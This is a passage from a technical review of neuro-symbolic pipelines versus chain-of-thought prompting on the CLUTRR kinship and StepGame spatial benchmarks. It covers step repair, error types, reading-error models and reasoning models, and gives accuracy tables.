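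Better rules may also explain part of the pipeline's lead. Chen and Ma filled the gaps in its learned table with entries from CLUTRR's own table, while the prompted model had to rely on what it had already learned about kinship.

How much this advantage matters depends on how often the models used wrong rules, which Chen and Ma measured as part of their third method.

### Checking and repairing the written steps

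The third method, Reason Popper-ly, keeps the chain of thought and uses the rule table to correct it. The model first writes a complete solution, marking which steps it inferred and from which earlier steps. A program then goes through the inferred steps:

1. It turns each step into a claim about three relations, for example that a brother's daughter is a niece, after putting the relations in the direction that the chain requires.
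2. It looks up the first two relations in the table. If the table gives a different result from the model's, the program marks the step as wrong. If the table has no entry for the pair, the program leaves the step alone.
3. It replaces the wrong relation with the one in the table and deletes everything after that step.
4. The model continues from the corrected step, with a note about the type of error.

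The process repeats until the program finds no more errors. The model then gives its final answer with the repaired solution in its context. The table shows this method's accuracy in per cent and, in brackets, its difference from the pipeline in percentage points.

| Model | k = 2–3 | k = 4–5 | k = 6–7 | k = 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 73.2 (−1.8) | 72.8 (+1.8) | 67.4 (+10.7) | 61.9 (+15.2) |
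| Gemma-4 E4B | 77.8 (−0.5) | 74.7 (+3.0) | 66.2 (+11.7) | 62.7 (+20.5) |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 70.4 (+6.4) | 63.7 (+9.3) | 52.3 (+12.4) | 42.5 (+9.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 (+0.8) | 79.7 (+3.8) | 73.3 (+2.0) | 71.4 (+4.6) |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6 (−0.3) | 85.3 (+4.9) | 79.6 (+7.9) | 75.1 (+5.6) |

Repair improved on plain chain-of-thought prompting for every model in every band. In the longest band, it raised GPT-5.4 from 59.9% to 75.1% and Gemma from 14.4% to 62.7%. Since the program changed only steps that conflicted with the table, many failures on long chains must have started with a local error that a simple lookup can find.

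On short chains, the repair method and the pipeline were about equal for every model except LLaMA. On long chains, the repair method was ahead for all five models, although its leads for the two commercial models were within the error margins. Chen and Ma write that the pipeline's "relative advantage" decreases as reasoning depth grows, but this refers only to its comparison with the repair method. Against plain chain-of-thought prompting, the pipeline's advantage grew for four of the five models.

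Chen and Ma attribute the pipeline's weaker results on long chains to errors in extracting facts and building the family graph. A missing fact can leave no path between the two people, and a false one can create a shortcut that the search follows. In the repair method, the model goes back to the story as it writes, and a program corrects only how the model combines the facts. The model also gets further attempts whenever the program finds an error. The pipeline's reader does not, so part of the repair method's lead may come from those extra attempts.

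The method works only if the written steps influence the final answer. If the answer were already determined before the model wrote its steps, correcting them would not change it. Chen and Ma acknowledge this, and the improvement they found suggests that the steps influenced the answer in many of these cases.

### Which steps go wrong

The program sorts each wrong step into one of four types. The Brett story from the beginning can illustrate all four. In the story, Frank's father is Brett, Frank's brother is Boyd, and Boyd's son is Jim. The question is what Jim is to Brett.

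- Wrong rule: the model has the right two relations but combines them incorrectly, for example by concluding that a son's son is a nephew.
- Missing inversion: the model uses a stated relation without turning it round. If it starts from Brett but keeps the word "father", it combines "father" and "brother" and makes Boyd Brett's uncle.
- Reversed direction: the model gives the inverse of the correct result, such as "grandfather" for "grandson".
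- Unsupported premise: the model relies on a relation that neither the story nor an earlier step provides.

Among the small models, wrong rules were the most common type of error, making up 43% to 49% of detected errors, and the two kinds of direction error made up most of the rest. Among the commercial models, missing inversions accounted for 75% of GPT-5.4's errors and 78% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, while wrong rules accounted for only 16% and 4%.

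Access to the benchmark's rule table could explain a substantial part of the pipeline's lead over the small models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 already applied nearly all the rules as CLUTRR does, so the table can't have given the pipeline much advantage over them. The pipeline's more important advantage was probably that its program inverts relations automatically. In Zhu and colleagues' older results, wrong rules caused 65% of GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's sampled errors. But those models received the relations in path order and had nothing to invert, so the decline in that share since then may be smaller than it looks.

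Unsupported premises made up at most 2% of detected errors in any model, but the models may have misread the stories more often than this figure suggests. If a model lists a misread relation as a stated fact and then combines it correctly with another, the step agrees with the table and the program doesn't flag it. The percentages are shares of detected errors, not of questions, and GPT-5.4 made many fewer errors overall than the small models did.

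### Fitting the error model to GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4's results can be used to estimate r (reading) and c (composing) in the error model r^k × c^(k−1). The pipeline's accuracy gives r, and its lead over chain-of-thought prompting gives c.

With r = 0.96 and c = 0.985, and assuming that each length within a band is equally common, the formula gives these results in per cent:

| k | Pipeline, measured | Pipeline, formula | Chain of thought, measured | Chain of thought, formula |
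|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 89.2 | 88.3 |
| 4–5 | 80.4 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 79.0 |
| 6–7 | 71.8 | 76.7 | 68.2 | 70.6 |
| 8–10 | 69.5 | 69.3 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

All eight predictions are within five points of the measured scores, and most are much closer. The formula fits the pipeline's scores less well. They fell 12 points between the first and second bands but only two between the third and fourth, while the formula predicts a steadier decline. The margins of error are wide enough for this mismatch to be chance.

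The repaired solutions provide a second way to estimate r. If the repair removes all composition errors, the errors that remain should come from reading. On that assumption, r = 0.967 reproduces the repair method's four scores to within about one point, and adding c = 0.974 reproduces the chain-of-thought scores almost as well:

| k | Repaired, measured | Repaired, formula | Chain of thought, measured | Chain of thought, formula |
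|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 92.6 | 92.0 | 89.2 | 88.4 |
| 4–5 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| 6–7 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
| 8–10 | 75.1 | 74.0 | 59.9 | 60.0 |

The fit is closer than we would expect given the error margins, so some of it is luck. Even so, GPT-5.4's decline looks like the result of a roughly constant error rate at each step. These figures don't suggest that its reasoning suddenly breaks down at any particular chain length.

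The second estimate also changes the breakdown of errors. In the longest band, GPT-5.4 got about 40% of questions wrong with chain-of-thought prompting. Replacing its reasoning with the pipeline lowered the error rate by 10 percentage points, and repairing its reasoning lowered it by 15. The pipeline result understates the effect of GPT-5.4's errors in combining relations because the pipeline adds extraction errors of its own.

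In these fits, c covers inverting relations as well as composing them, because the pipeline's program does both and the repair method corrects mistakes in both. With c = 0.974, GPT-5.4 makes about 2.6 errors per hundred steps. If the detected errors are representative, about 2 of these are missing inversions and fewer than 0.5 are wrong rules. Similarly, r includes faulty stories as well as misread ones. Together, faulty and misread stories lower GPT-5.4's score on the longest chains by about 25 points even after repair, more than all the errors that the rule table could correct.

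## How errors in reading the story limit symbolic pipelines

GPT-5.4 still missed about a quarter of the longest CLUTRR questions after a program had repaired its written steps, probably because it misread some stories or the stories themselves contained errors. A symbolic pipeline is at least as vulnerable to such errors, because its program works only from the list of facts extracted from the story. It cannot check those facts against the story, so it uses wrong ones as if they were correct.

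### How misreadings add up in DSR-LM

Zhang and colleagues found that failures in DSR-LM, the trained system that gives each fact a probability, usually begin in the reader. For example, the reader took the sentence "Christopher and Guillermina are having a father-daughter dance" to mean that the two were husband and wife. Every relation composed from that fact is then likely to be wrong too.

The reader was right 84.69% of the time when tested on single relations. If misreadings are independent and each one makes the answer wrong, accuracy would be 0.8469^k even with perfect rules, or about 19% at k = 10. The middle column below gives this prediction as a percentage.

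| k | Every misreading fatal (r = 0.847) | Reader with r = 0.917 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72 | 84 |
| 4 | 51 | 71 |
| 6 | 37 | 59 |
| 8 | 26 | 50 |
| 10 | 19 | 42 |

DSR-LM scored 60.98% overall, much better than the prediction, which averages only 40% over the nine lengths. Its measured curve also falls with length, but stays above those of the baselines from k = 4 onwards. To average 61%, a perfect composer would need a reader that was right about 91.7% of the time, as in the last column. So only a little more than half of DSR-LM's misreadings seem to have led to a wrong answer, if we ignore lucky guesses.

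Part of the recovery probably comes from the overlapping text windows, because several windows can include the same two people. If a pronoun is unclear in one window, a neighbouring sentence in another may show whom it refers to. The overlap helps less with the father-daughter dance, because the reader is likely to misunderstand the phrase in every window that contains it.

Weighted facts help in a different way, by keeping the reader's less probable choices. The 84.69% counts only its first choice, but DSR-LM uses the others too. Suppose the reader gives "husband" a probability of 0.6 and "father" 0.3 for Christopher's relation to Guillermina, and the question is how Christopher's brother is related to her. CLUTRR has no label for a husband's brother, so the more probable reading gives no answer. A father's brother is an uncle, so DSR-LM can still answer "uncle", while a pipeline that kept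 only the first choice could not.

### Invented facts and false paths

A reader can also report a relation that isn't in the story. Such errors become more likely in longer stories, because the number of pairs of people grows faster than the chain. A clean story with k relations has k + 1 people, and k(k − 1)/2 pairs of them have no stated relation. That is one pair at k = 2 and 45 at k = 10. If a reader considered every pair and invented a harmful relation for 1% of them, it would spoil 1% of two-relation stories but 36% of ten-relation stories.

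In a clean story everyone is on the chain, so any invented link between two people creates a shortcut, which the breadth-first search in Chen and Ma's pipeline would follow. The shortcut does no harm if the invented relation is true. For example, if the reader outputs that Boyd is Brett's son, which the Brett story only implies, the program skips a step and still gets the right answer.

Mohsenvand measured both kinds of error in the November 2026 paper that also checked CLUTRR's labels. Mohsenvand used an unchanged copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter language model, to read the stories. For every two people named near each other, the model completed a phrase such as "Jim is Boyd's" with one of 20 relation words or "unknown". A small trained layer then composed the relations.

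The model correctly identified 88.6% of the stated relations. It also gave a relation for 31% of the pairs for which the story stated none, although some of these may have been correct inferences. Accepting only relations with a probability of at least 0.9 cut that share to 15.8%, but a strict threshold risks discarding true facts, and removing even one fact from a chain leaves no path through it.

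In the first version, the layer treated each relation as either true or false. It answered 34.6% of the test stories correctly, barely more than the 33.3% the language model scored on its own with written steps. At k = 10 it scored 19%, well below the model's 30%. If misreading stated relations were the only problem, we would expect a score of 0.886^10, or about 30%, so invented relations probably caused many of the remaining errors. A false relation can combine with many true ones, and the layer could not identify which of the resulting relations were less credible.

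### Choosing the cheapest derivation

The second version used the same readings but kept the model's confidence in each. A fact with probability p gets a penalty of −log p, which is zero for a fact the model is certain of and large for a doubtful one. The penalty for a derived relation is the sum of the penalties for the two relations it combines. If a relation can be derived in several ways, the layer keeps the derivation with the lowest penalty. It then answers with the lowest-penalty relation between the two people in the question.

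Take the Brett story again, with made-up probabilities. Suppose the model reads the three true facts with reasonable confidence but also invents a fact, that Jim is Frank's brother. With natural logarithms, the costs are:

| Relation | How the layer gets it | Probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| son(Brett, Frank) | read | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| brother(Frank, Boyd) | read | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| son(Boyd, Jim) | read | 0.90 | 0.11 |
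| brother(Frank, Jim) | read, but false | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| son(Brett, Boyd) | son + brother | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| grandson(Brett, Jim) | son + son | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| son(Brett, Jim) | son + false brother | 0.36 | 1.02 |

Treating all four readings as true would make Jim both Brett's grandson and his son. Adding the negative logarithms of the readings' probabilities gives "grandson" a total of 0.43 and "son" 1.02, and the lower total wins. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so this is close to DSR-LM's calculation. The main difference is that DSR-LM combines all the proofs of a relation, whereas Mohsenvand's layer keeps only the best one.

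The method is less reliable on long chains because each true fact lowers the combined probability of the correct derivation. A shorter derivation that uses an invented fact can then rank higher if that fact has a high probability. In the example, the method would choose "son" if the invented fact had a probability above 0.72. If every true fact had a probability of 0.9, an invented fact that replaced two of them would need a probability above 0.81 to rank higher, while one that replaced five would need only 0.59.

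Weighting still made a large difference. Mohsenvand used both of CLUTRR's long-chain test sets, one for systems trained on chains of two to four relations and the other for systems trained on chains of two or three. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Trained on k = 2–4: all stories | k = 10 | Trained on k = 2–3: all stories | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, written steps | 33.3 | 30 | 38.0 | 27 |
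| Layer, facts true or false | 34.6 | 19 | 36.9 | 14 |
| Layer, weighted facts | 56.5 | 51 | 60.6 | 48 |
| Layer, weighted facts, trained reader | 64.6 | 56 | 66.6 | 55 |

Weighting by confidence raised accuracy from 68.2% to 76.4% on validation stories, which had only two to four relations. On the first test set, which goes up to ten relations, it raised accuracy by 22 points. Weighting therefore helps most on long stories, where there are more invented facts to outweigh.

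DSR-LM also suggests that how a pipeline handles doubtful facts can matter more than a few points of reading accuracy. Its reader was less accurate than Qwen on single relations (84.69% against 88.6%), but the whole system scored 60.98% on the second test set, compared with 36.9% for a pipeline that treated Qwen's readings as true-or-false facts.

The language model's own score is a weak baseline because the model received only one example, invented to show the direction of a relation. Writing out steps raised its accuracy on the first test set only from 31.3% to 33.3%. Mohsenvand notes that using examples from the training stories or a larger model would improve the score.

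### Training the reader from answers

The last row of the table comes from a reader trained on CLUTRR. A linear map with 75,285 weights converts the language model's internal state just before it names a relation into scores for the 20 relations and "nothing stated". Mohsenvand first fitted the map to the model's own readings, then trained it using only the answers to the stories, keeping the language model and the composition rules fixed.

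Before this second stage, the map almost always chose the same relation as the language model, agreeing on 98% to 99% of validation pairs. But it scored only 45.8% on the first test set, nearly 11 points below the model's own weighted readings, because it was overconfident. Its highest probability was exactly 1 on about 80% of the test pairs, so those facts carried no penalty and many derivations tied. The map had lost the differences in confidence that the method needs to find the derivation with the lowest total penalty.

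Training from answers raised the score to 64.6% but made the readings less accurate. The trained map named 76.5% to 79.1% of stated relations correctly, down from 88.6%. It had begun using some relation names as codes that misdescribed the story but that the rules combined into the right answer. When Mohsenvand fed the trained readings to the true-or-false version, that version scored 33.5%, slightly less than before.

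This weakens a common argument for symbolic pipelines, that a person can inspect the facts and see where an answer came from. In this system, a correct answer may rest on facts that are wrong in the ordinary sense. DSR-LM's reader also learned from final answers, but it became almost as accurate as one trained on labelled relations.

Misreading also doesn't explain every failure. Even on test stories that the model had read without error, the layer scored 49% with true-or-false facts and 79% with weighted ones, while Mohsenvand had forecast at least 97%. If "without error" refers only to the stated relations, the model's readings of these stories may still have included invented ones. The layer also learned imperfect rules from the language model's noisy readings. It ended up with 74 to 81 rules, although CLUTRR uses 62, and its rules included all 62 in only three of six training runs.

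Extra rules can greatly reduce accuracy. With the true graphs as input, an earlier version of the layer that had learned about 100 extra rules scored between 47% and 63%, while the final version, with exactly 62 rules, scored 99%. Reading errors can therefore harm a pipeline that learns its rules from the same text in two ways, by corrupting the rules and by corrupting the facts. If the rules are written by hand, reading errors corrupt only the facts.

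### A thousand template sentences

In a companion test, Mohsenvand made the text almost trivial to read. Each sentence states who is someone's parent, in one of eight fixed wordings such as "Tom Baker's mother is Maria Lopez", and the question is whether one person is another's ancestor. The layer trained on texts of up to 16 statements, written in six of the wordings. The test used all eight wordings and texts of up to 1,000 statements, with chains several hundred statements long.

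The layer answered every test question correctly at every size in all six training runs. Qwen2.5-7B on its own scored 74% with 16 statements. From 64 statements onwards it did no better than chance, and with 1,000 it scored 44% on questions whose answers were half yes and half no. But the model had to answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any steps first, so the test doesn't measure how well chain-of-thought prompting would work with 1,000 statements.

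The layer also had help that the model did not. A separate procedure matched the names and grouped sentences with the same wording. The language model identified the parent in each sentence, and the majority answer then applied to every sentence in that group. This pooling can make up for a model that often misreads individual sentences. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B got the direction of one wording right only 57% of the time, but the majority over many sentences was still correct. Crowd-written stories don't repeat their wording in this way.

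Pooling hardly mattered with the 7B model, which read 24,190 of 24,192 sentences correctly. The layer still scored 99% at 1,000 statements when it used each reading separately. At the model's reading error rate, a chain of 500 statements would have no misreadings about 96% of the time. At the CLUTRR rate of 88.6% correct per relation, a chain of six would contain a misreading more than half the time.

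Mohsenvand also proved that every layer that learned this task or a simpler version of it would answer correctly for any number of statements, provided that its input was correct and nobody was their own ancestor. The proof does not extend to the weighted method on CLUTRR. Long chains do not hinder the composing step, and the system loses accuracy on CLUTRR because of the stories and what it learns from them.

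### Knowledge-graph grounding for small models

Extraction errors do even more damage when a very small model reads the story. In *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026) tested Gemma 3 with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. The language model first extracts the family relations from a CLUTRR story, and a program adds the inverse of each one. A graph network trained on chains of two to four relations then predicts the answer. The language model receives this prediction and its confidence score as a hint, then gives the final answer.

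The extraction step recovered about 71% of the true facts on average. The graph network answered 60.69% of questions correctly when given the true facts and 24.88% when given the facts extracted by the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. The table shows the language models' results in per cent.

| Input to the language model | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 7.5 | 16.1 | 13.5 |
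| Story and extracted facts | 6.0 | 16.6 | 1.6 |
| Story and hint | 12.6 | 20.3 | 19.8 |
| Story, extracted facts and hint | 12.4 | 20.5 | 15.0 |
| Story and the correct answer as a hint | 34.2 | 62.8 | 59.2 |

The hint raised all three models' scores by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. Adding the extracted facts did not help two of them and hurt the larger Gemma, whose score fell from 19.8% to 15.0%. Kelesis and colleagues call this a distraction effect, in which wrong facts in the prompt mislead the model even when it also has a useful hint.

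The design also loses some of the graph network's correct predictions. An ordinary pipeline would return the program's answer, but here the language model answers after seeing the network's predictions. On the facts extracted by the larger Gemma, those predictions were right 24.88% of the time, but Gemma scored at most 19.8% after seeing them. Even when given the correct answer as a hint, no model got more than 63% right from the story.

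Reading errors alone cannot explain such low scores. With extracted facts or hints, most of the models barely exceeded 5% on two-relation stories, but a reader that finds 71% of facts should find both in about half of those stories. The prompts are a likely cause. The models were instructed to treat names as abstract identifiers and disregard the gender associated with them, although CLUTRR's answers depend on gender. They were also instructed to give only the answer in a fixed format, which left no room for written steps. In Chen and Ma's tests, Llama 3.2 3B scored between 19% and 39% with chain-of-thought prompting, depending on length, compared with 16% in this study. The study provides good evidence that extracted facts can ruin a trained graph network's accuracy, but only weak evidence about the best that small models can do, and it doesn't compare a pipeline with chain-of-thought prompting.

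### Errors that only pipelines make

Some reading errors affect both approaches, because composing relations exactly cannot correct wrong facts. If a model misreads Christopher and Guillermina as married, it will go wrong whether it writes that in a chain of thought or passes it to a program. The same is true if it mistakes someone's gender or if the story itself names the wrong person.

Other errors arise only because a pipeline turns the story into a fixed list of facts before reasoning. Mohsenvand's reader had to judge every pair of people named near each other, which gave it many chances to add false relations. A model writing a chain of thought can state only the facts it needs to combine. It can also return to the story when two facts don't fit together, while a program with a missing fact may find no path and stop.

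Mistakes in names and the direction of relations also matter more to a program than to a prompted model. If the reading step merges Edd and Washington into "Edd Washington", an easy mistake in one unpunctuated CLUTRR sentence, the graph has one nonexistent person in place of two real characters. If it records a father as a son, the program follows the link the wrong way. A prompted model can make the same mistakes, but it still has the original sentence in its context at the next step.

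On chains of eight to ten relations, Chen and Ma's repair method outscored their pipeline by about 6 points with GPT-5.4 and 21 with Gemma-4 E4B. This gap is a rough estimate of how much the fixed list of facts lowers the pipeline's score. The true effect may be smaller, since the repair method also gives the model extra attempts.

Weighting facts by confidence can reduce the effect of reading errors. Path-of-Thoughts (Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues) instead follows several paths through the graph, so that one bad link need not decide the answer. Both methods depend on the correct reading being somewhere among the facts. If a story states a relation only once and the reader confidently gets it wrong, there may be no correct fact to outweigh the error.

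## How reasoning models change the comparison

Reasoning models are language models trained to reason at length before they answer, and many have a setting for how much effort to spend on that reasoning. In an ordinary chain of thought, a mistake usually goes uncorrected. With longer reasoning, the model can reread the story, try another sequence of relations linking the two people, and check a result before using it.

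### What a long working can repair

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (So, Sun and colleagues, 2025) prints part of the reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025. R1 was given a list of facts about ten relatives, labelled P0 to P9, and had to find every grandson. While listing P9's children, it wrote "Wait, that's conflicting. Let me check again" and went back through the numbered facts, although there was no conflict. The second pass gave three sons and a daughter, and R1 then inferred that P2 was P9's husband because he was the father of all four. It wrote down a plan for finding grandsons only after this.

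The simple error model can include this kind of checking. Suppose a model notices and corrects a wrong composition with probability d. The chance that a composition ends up right rises from c to c + (1 − c)d, which is 0.99 when c = 0.95 and d = 0.8. At k = 10, all nine compositions are right 91% of the time, compared with 63% without checking. If r = 0.97, a perfect composer's lead over the model shrinks from 27 percentage points to 6.

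Checking can also lead a model to replace a correct step with a wrong one. If this happens to each correct step with probability f, checking helps only when (1 − c)d is greater than cf. In this example, f must be below about 4%.

Rereading can raise r in the same way. It also helps a pipeline that uses a reasoning model to extract its facts, so a fair comparison uses the same model at the same reasoning effort for both methods.

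### DeepSeek-R1 on families of 10, 20 and 40

So and colleagues compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which don't have this training. For each question, they generated 100 families at each of three sizes and listed the parent–child facts in random order. The models had to find every case of one relation and return a grid of zeros and ones with a row and a column for each person, except on the question about sisters, which needed only one entry per person. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported cases that are right with the share of true cases reported, and a perfect score is 1.

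| Question | Facts to combine | R1: 10 people | 20 | 40 | GPT-4o: 10 people | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a sister? | 2 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Grandsons | 2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aunts | 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Paternal great-aunts | 4 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepSeek-V3 never scored above 0.2 on the last three questions. R1 therefore did far better than both models, at least on problems with up to 20 people.

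Family size and chain length are different measures, however. Finding a grandson takes two stated relations in a family of any size. A larger family adds facts to search through and many more answers to write. With 40 people, the grid has 1,600 entries. So and colleagues found that R1's output was often cut off or malformed, and they scored those cases as zero. R1 still scored 0.89 on the sister question, which needed only 40 entries. The zeros therefore mostly show that R1 ran out of room to write its answer.

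The low scores for great-aunts may have a second cause. The formula that defines the correct answers counts the sisters of either grandfather, including the mother's father, but most people would take "paternal great-aunt" to mean a sister of one of the father's parents. If the prompt gave only the name of the relation, as the published prompt for grandsons does, R1 could lose marks by using the ordinary meaning.

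### Path-of-Thoughts: one extraction, two ways to compose

Path-of-Thoughts, a three-stage system, allows a closer comparison on CLUTRR stories. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues first posted the paper in December 2024 and later added results for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

The language model first reads the story and, in one reply, writes out the relations, each person's gender and the question. In one example, Edd takes his sister Marion to lunch, and Edd's son Washington goes to the movies with his uncle Bird. The model lists these three relations and writes the question as how Bird is related to Marion.

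A program then finds every path between the two people using a depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it goes, then backs up and tries the next. Here the only path runs from Marion through Edd and Washington to Bird.

The third stage composes the relations on each path. In one version, the solver Clingo does this with the rules that Yang and colleagues wrote for LLM-ASP. In the other, the language model receives the path in plain sentences, without the original story, and reasons through it step by step. This second version needs no written rules, and Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues also tried it on 73 stories about Chinese kinship, which has over 500 titles and separate words for a father's brother and a mother's brother. GPT-4o scored 71.2% with this method and 68.5% with chain-of-thought prompting, a difference of two stories.

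The two versions share the first two stages, so the difference in their accuracy shows how well the model composes relations once it has a path. The table gives the percentage of CLUTRR questions answered correctly.

| Method | GPT-4o | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-5, minimal effort | GPT-5, medium effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 45.5 | 58.4 | 47.9 | 28.6 | 73.2 |
| Chain of thought | 57.6 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 55.2 | 70.2 |
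| Chain of thought, majority of five | 59.4 | 64.6 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 71.1 |
| Path-of-Thoughts, model composes | 61.9 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 65.0 | 71.5 |
| Path-of-Thoughts, solver composes | 67.7 | 65.9 | 67.6 | 65.4 | 72.3 |
| LLM-ASP | 56.7 | 20.2 | 67.3 | 2.3 | 44.0 |

With GPT-4o, the solver version beat chain-of-thought prompting by 10 points. With GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, it led by only 2 points and got about nine fewer stories right than asking the question directly, even though the scoring accepts a match with any of the answers a system returns. On average, then, GPT-5 gained almost nothing from the solver at this effort setting.

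At minimal reasoning effort, the solver's 10-point lead over chain-of-thought prompting returned. Given the path it had extracted, GPT-5 composed the relations about as well as the solver, scoring 65.0% against 65.4%, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini fell 6 to 7 points short of the solver even when given the path. GPT-5 scored 55.2% when it had to work from the whole story, so most of its difficulty was in finding the path and following it. At medium effort, its long reasoning seems to replace the separate path search.

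More reasoning effort also improved reading. The solver composes relations the same way at either effort setting, so the rise in its score with GPT-5 from 65.4% to 72.3% must come from better facts. Chain-of-thought prompting gained 15 points, some of which probably also came from better reading.

These CLUTRR scores combine all chain lengths from two to ten, so prompting could be ahead on short chains and behind on long ones without the averages showing it. Chen and Ma separated the lengths for the newer GPT-5.4, and their pipeline still led chain-of-thought prompting by about 10 points at k = 8 to 10. Current models may be able to score higher than GPT-5's 73.2%, and the benchmark leaves room for that, since SatLM had already scored 80.1% on similar stories.

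The results for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, need some caution because its reasoning may sometimes have been cut short. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues limited every model except GPT-5 to 4,096 tokens of output (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write).

### Spatial questions with 3, 4 and 10 relations

On StepGame, the benchmark about the positions of objects, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues do report results separately for each length, with 1,000 questions per length. The table compares the percentages for chain-of-thought prompting ("Steps") and the solver version of Path-of-Thoughts.

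| Model | k = 3: Steps | Solver | k = 4: Steps | Solver | k = 10: Steps | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.4 | 88.2 | 61.0 | 92.9 | 40.0 | 86.3 |
| o1-mini | 68.5 | 82.8 | 61.8 | 88.3 | 37.5 | 80.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 88.0 | 70.2 | 92.6 | 44.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 69.3 | 88.8 | 76.9 | 93.2 | 60.5 | 87.8 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 89.4 | 89.2 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 82.0 | 87.8 |

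At k = 10, the solver led GPT-4o by 46 points but led GPT-5 at medium effort by only 6. About 11% of StepGame's labels are wrong, so the solver was close to the highest possible score, and GPT-5 was not far behind. But GPT-5 lost some accuracy as the questions got longer. It matched the solver at k = 3 and trailed it by 4 points at k = 4.

Relations are much easier to extract from StepGame's sentences than from CLUTRR's, which explains why the solver does so well. In a separate test, GPT-4-turbo read 1,000 artificial stories of 20 StepGame sentences each. With the Path-of-Thoughts prompt, it extracted every relation correctly from 95.9% of the stories, equivalent to about one error per 500 sentences.

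The prompted models may have been at a small disadvantage because one of the worked examples in the StepGame prompt has an answer that contradicts its working. The steps place X to the "top right" of U, but the answer given is "right", which is correct. This probably didn't matter much for GPT-4o, which scored 37.7% at k = 10 with no examples.

### When path search helps, and when it doesn't

To measure what the path search adds, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues removed it and tested GPT-4o again. When the language model composed the relations, its CLUTRR score fell from 61.9% to 50.7%, below ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and its StepGame score at k = 10 fell from 48.7% to 38.8%. The solver's CLUTRR score hardly changed, at 67.7% with the search and 67.2% without it. The solver can ignore irrelevant facts, which distract the language model.

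The solver did need path search when facts contradicted each other. In another test, the researchers added wrong or irrelevant links to the true family graphs but left the path to the answer intact. Without path search, the solver's accuracy fell steeply as they added more links, because a contradiction anywhere in the family can stop it. With path search, the solver received only the facts on one path at a time and stayed accurate.

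Following several paths raised the solver version's accuracy by about 3 points. The gain came from the 312 of 1,048 CLUTRR stories in which GPT-4o's extracted facts gave more than one path, where using every path raised accuracy from about 64% to 74%. The facts gave a single path in 697 stories and no path in 39, and the system got all 39 wrong.

Many of these extra paths were probably repeats of the same path, because CLUTRR stories sometimes state a relation more than once. In one story, Nicholas is "Hessie's husband" and later has lunch with "his wife Hessie". One relation stated twice gives two paths, and two relations stated twice give four, which would explain why 175 stories had two paths and 75 had four, but only 13 had three. If GPT-4o misreads one of the two statements, the other still leads to the right answer.

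### Why LLM-ASP collapsed with GPT-5

LLM-ASP scored 56.7% on CLUTRR with GPT-4o, but 44.0% with GPT-5 at medium effort and 2.3% at minimal effort. Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues do not explain the drop. The solver and its rules can't be the cause, because Path-of-Thoughts used the same ones and scored 65.4% at minimal effort, so the problem must be in what GPT-5 passed to the solver.

The prompt is a likely cause of the collapse. Yang and colleagues' original system took the two people in the question from the dataset. For the new comparison, the model also had to write the question as a fact, such as query("Raquel", "Margaret"). The StepGame prompt includes this requirement, and LLM-ASP scored 88.1% on StepGame at k = 10 with GPT-5 at medium effort. The CLUTRR prompt doesn't include it, has an instruction not to answer the query, and leaves the query line out of the first of its eight examples.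 A model that followed the wording closely might omit the line, leaving the solver with no question to answer. This explanation is an inference, but the collapse shows that a change of model can break a pipeline even when the new model is better at the task.

### What the extra working costs

For GPT-4o on three-relation StepGame questions, Zhang, Alomrani and colleagues also measured the average cost per question.

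| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Seconds | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 250 | 197 | 2.9 | 68.6 |
| Chain of thought | 2,252 | 235 | 3.0 | 69.4 |
| Path-of-Thoughts, model composes | 2,645 | 204 | 3.4 | 73.4 |
| Path-of-Thoughts, solver composes | 1,360 | 56 | 2.1 | 88.2 |

The solver version produced a quarter as much text as chain-of-thought prompting and was also the fastest and most accurate. GPT-4o wrote almost as much in answer to the direct question as it did with the chain-of-thought prompt, so it must have been writing out steps without being told to. That would explain why the scores for these two prompts are so close.

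These counts don't cover GPT-5, whose long workings are the main expense. Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025) give an idea of the scale for a much smaller model in *SLR*. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on logic puzzles that require finding the rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. They then tested it on CLUTRR alongside the original model and a version trained to imitate R1's workings. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

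| CLUTRR test | Llama 3.1 8B | Trained on train puzzles | Trained on R1's workings |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2 to 10, first set | 10.2 | 19.1 | 24.0 |
| k = 2 to 10, second set | 9.5 | 16.4 | 25.0 |
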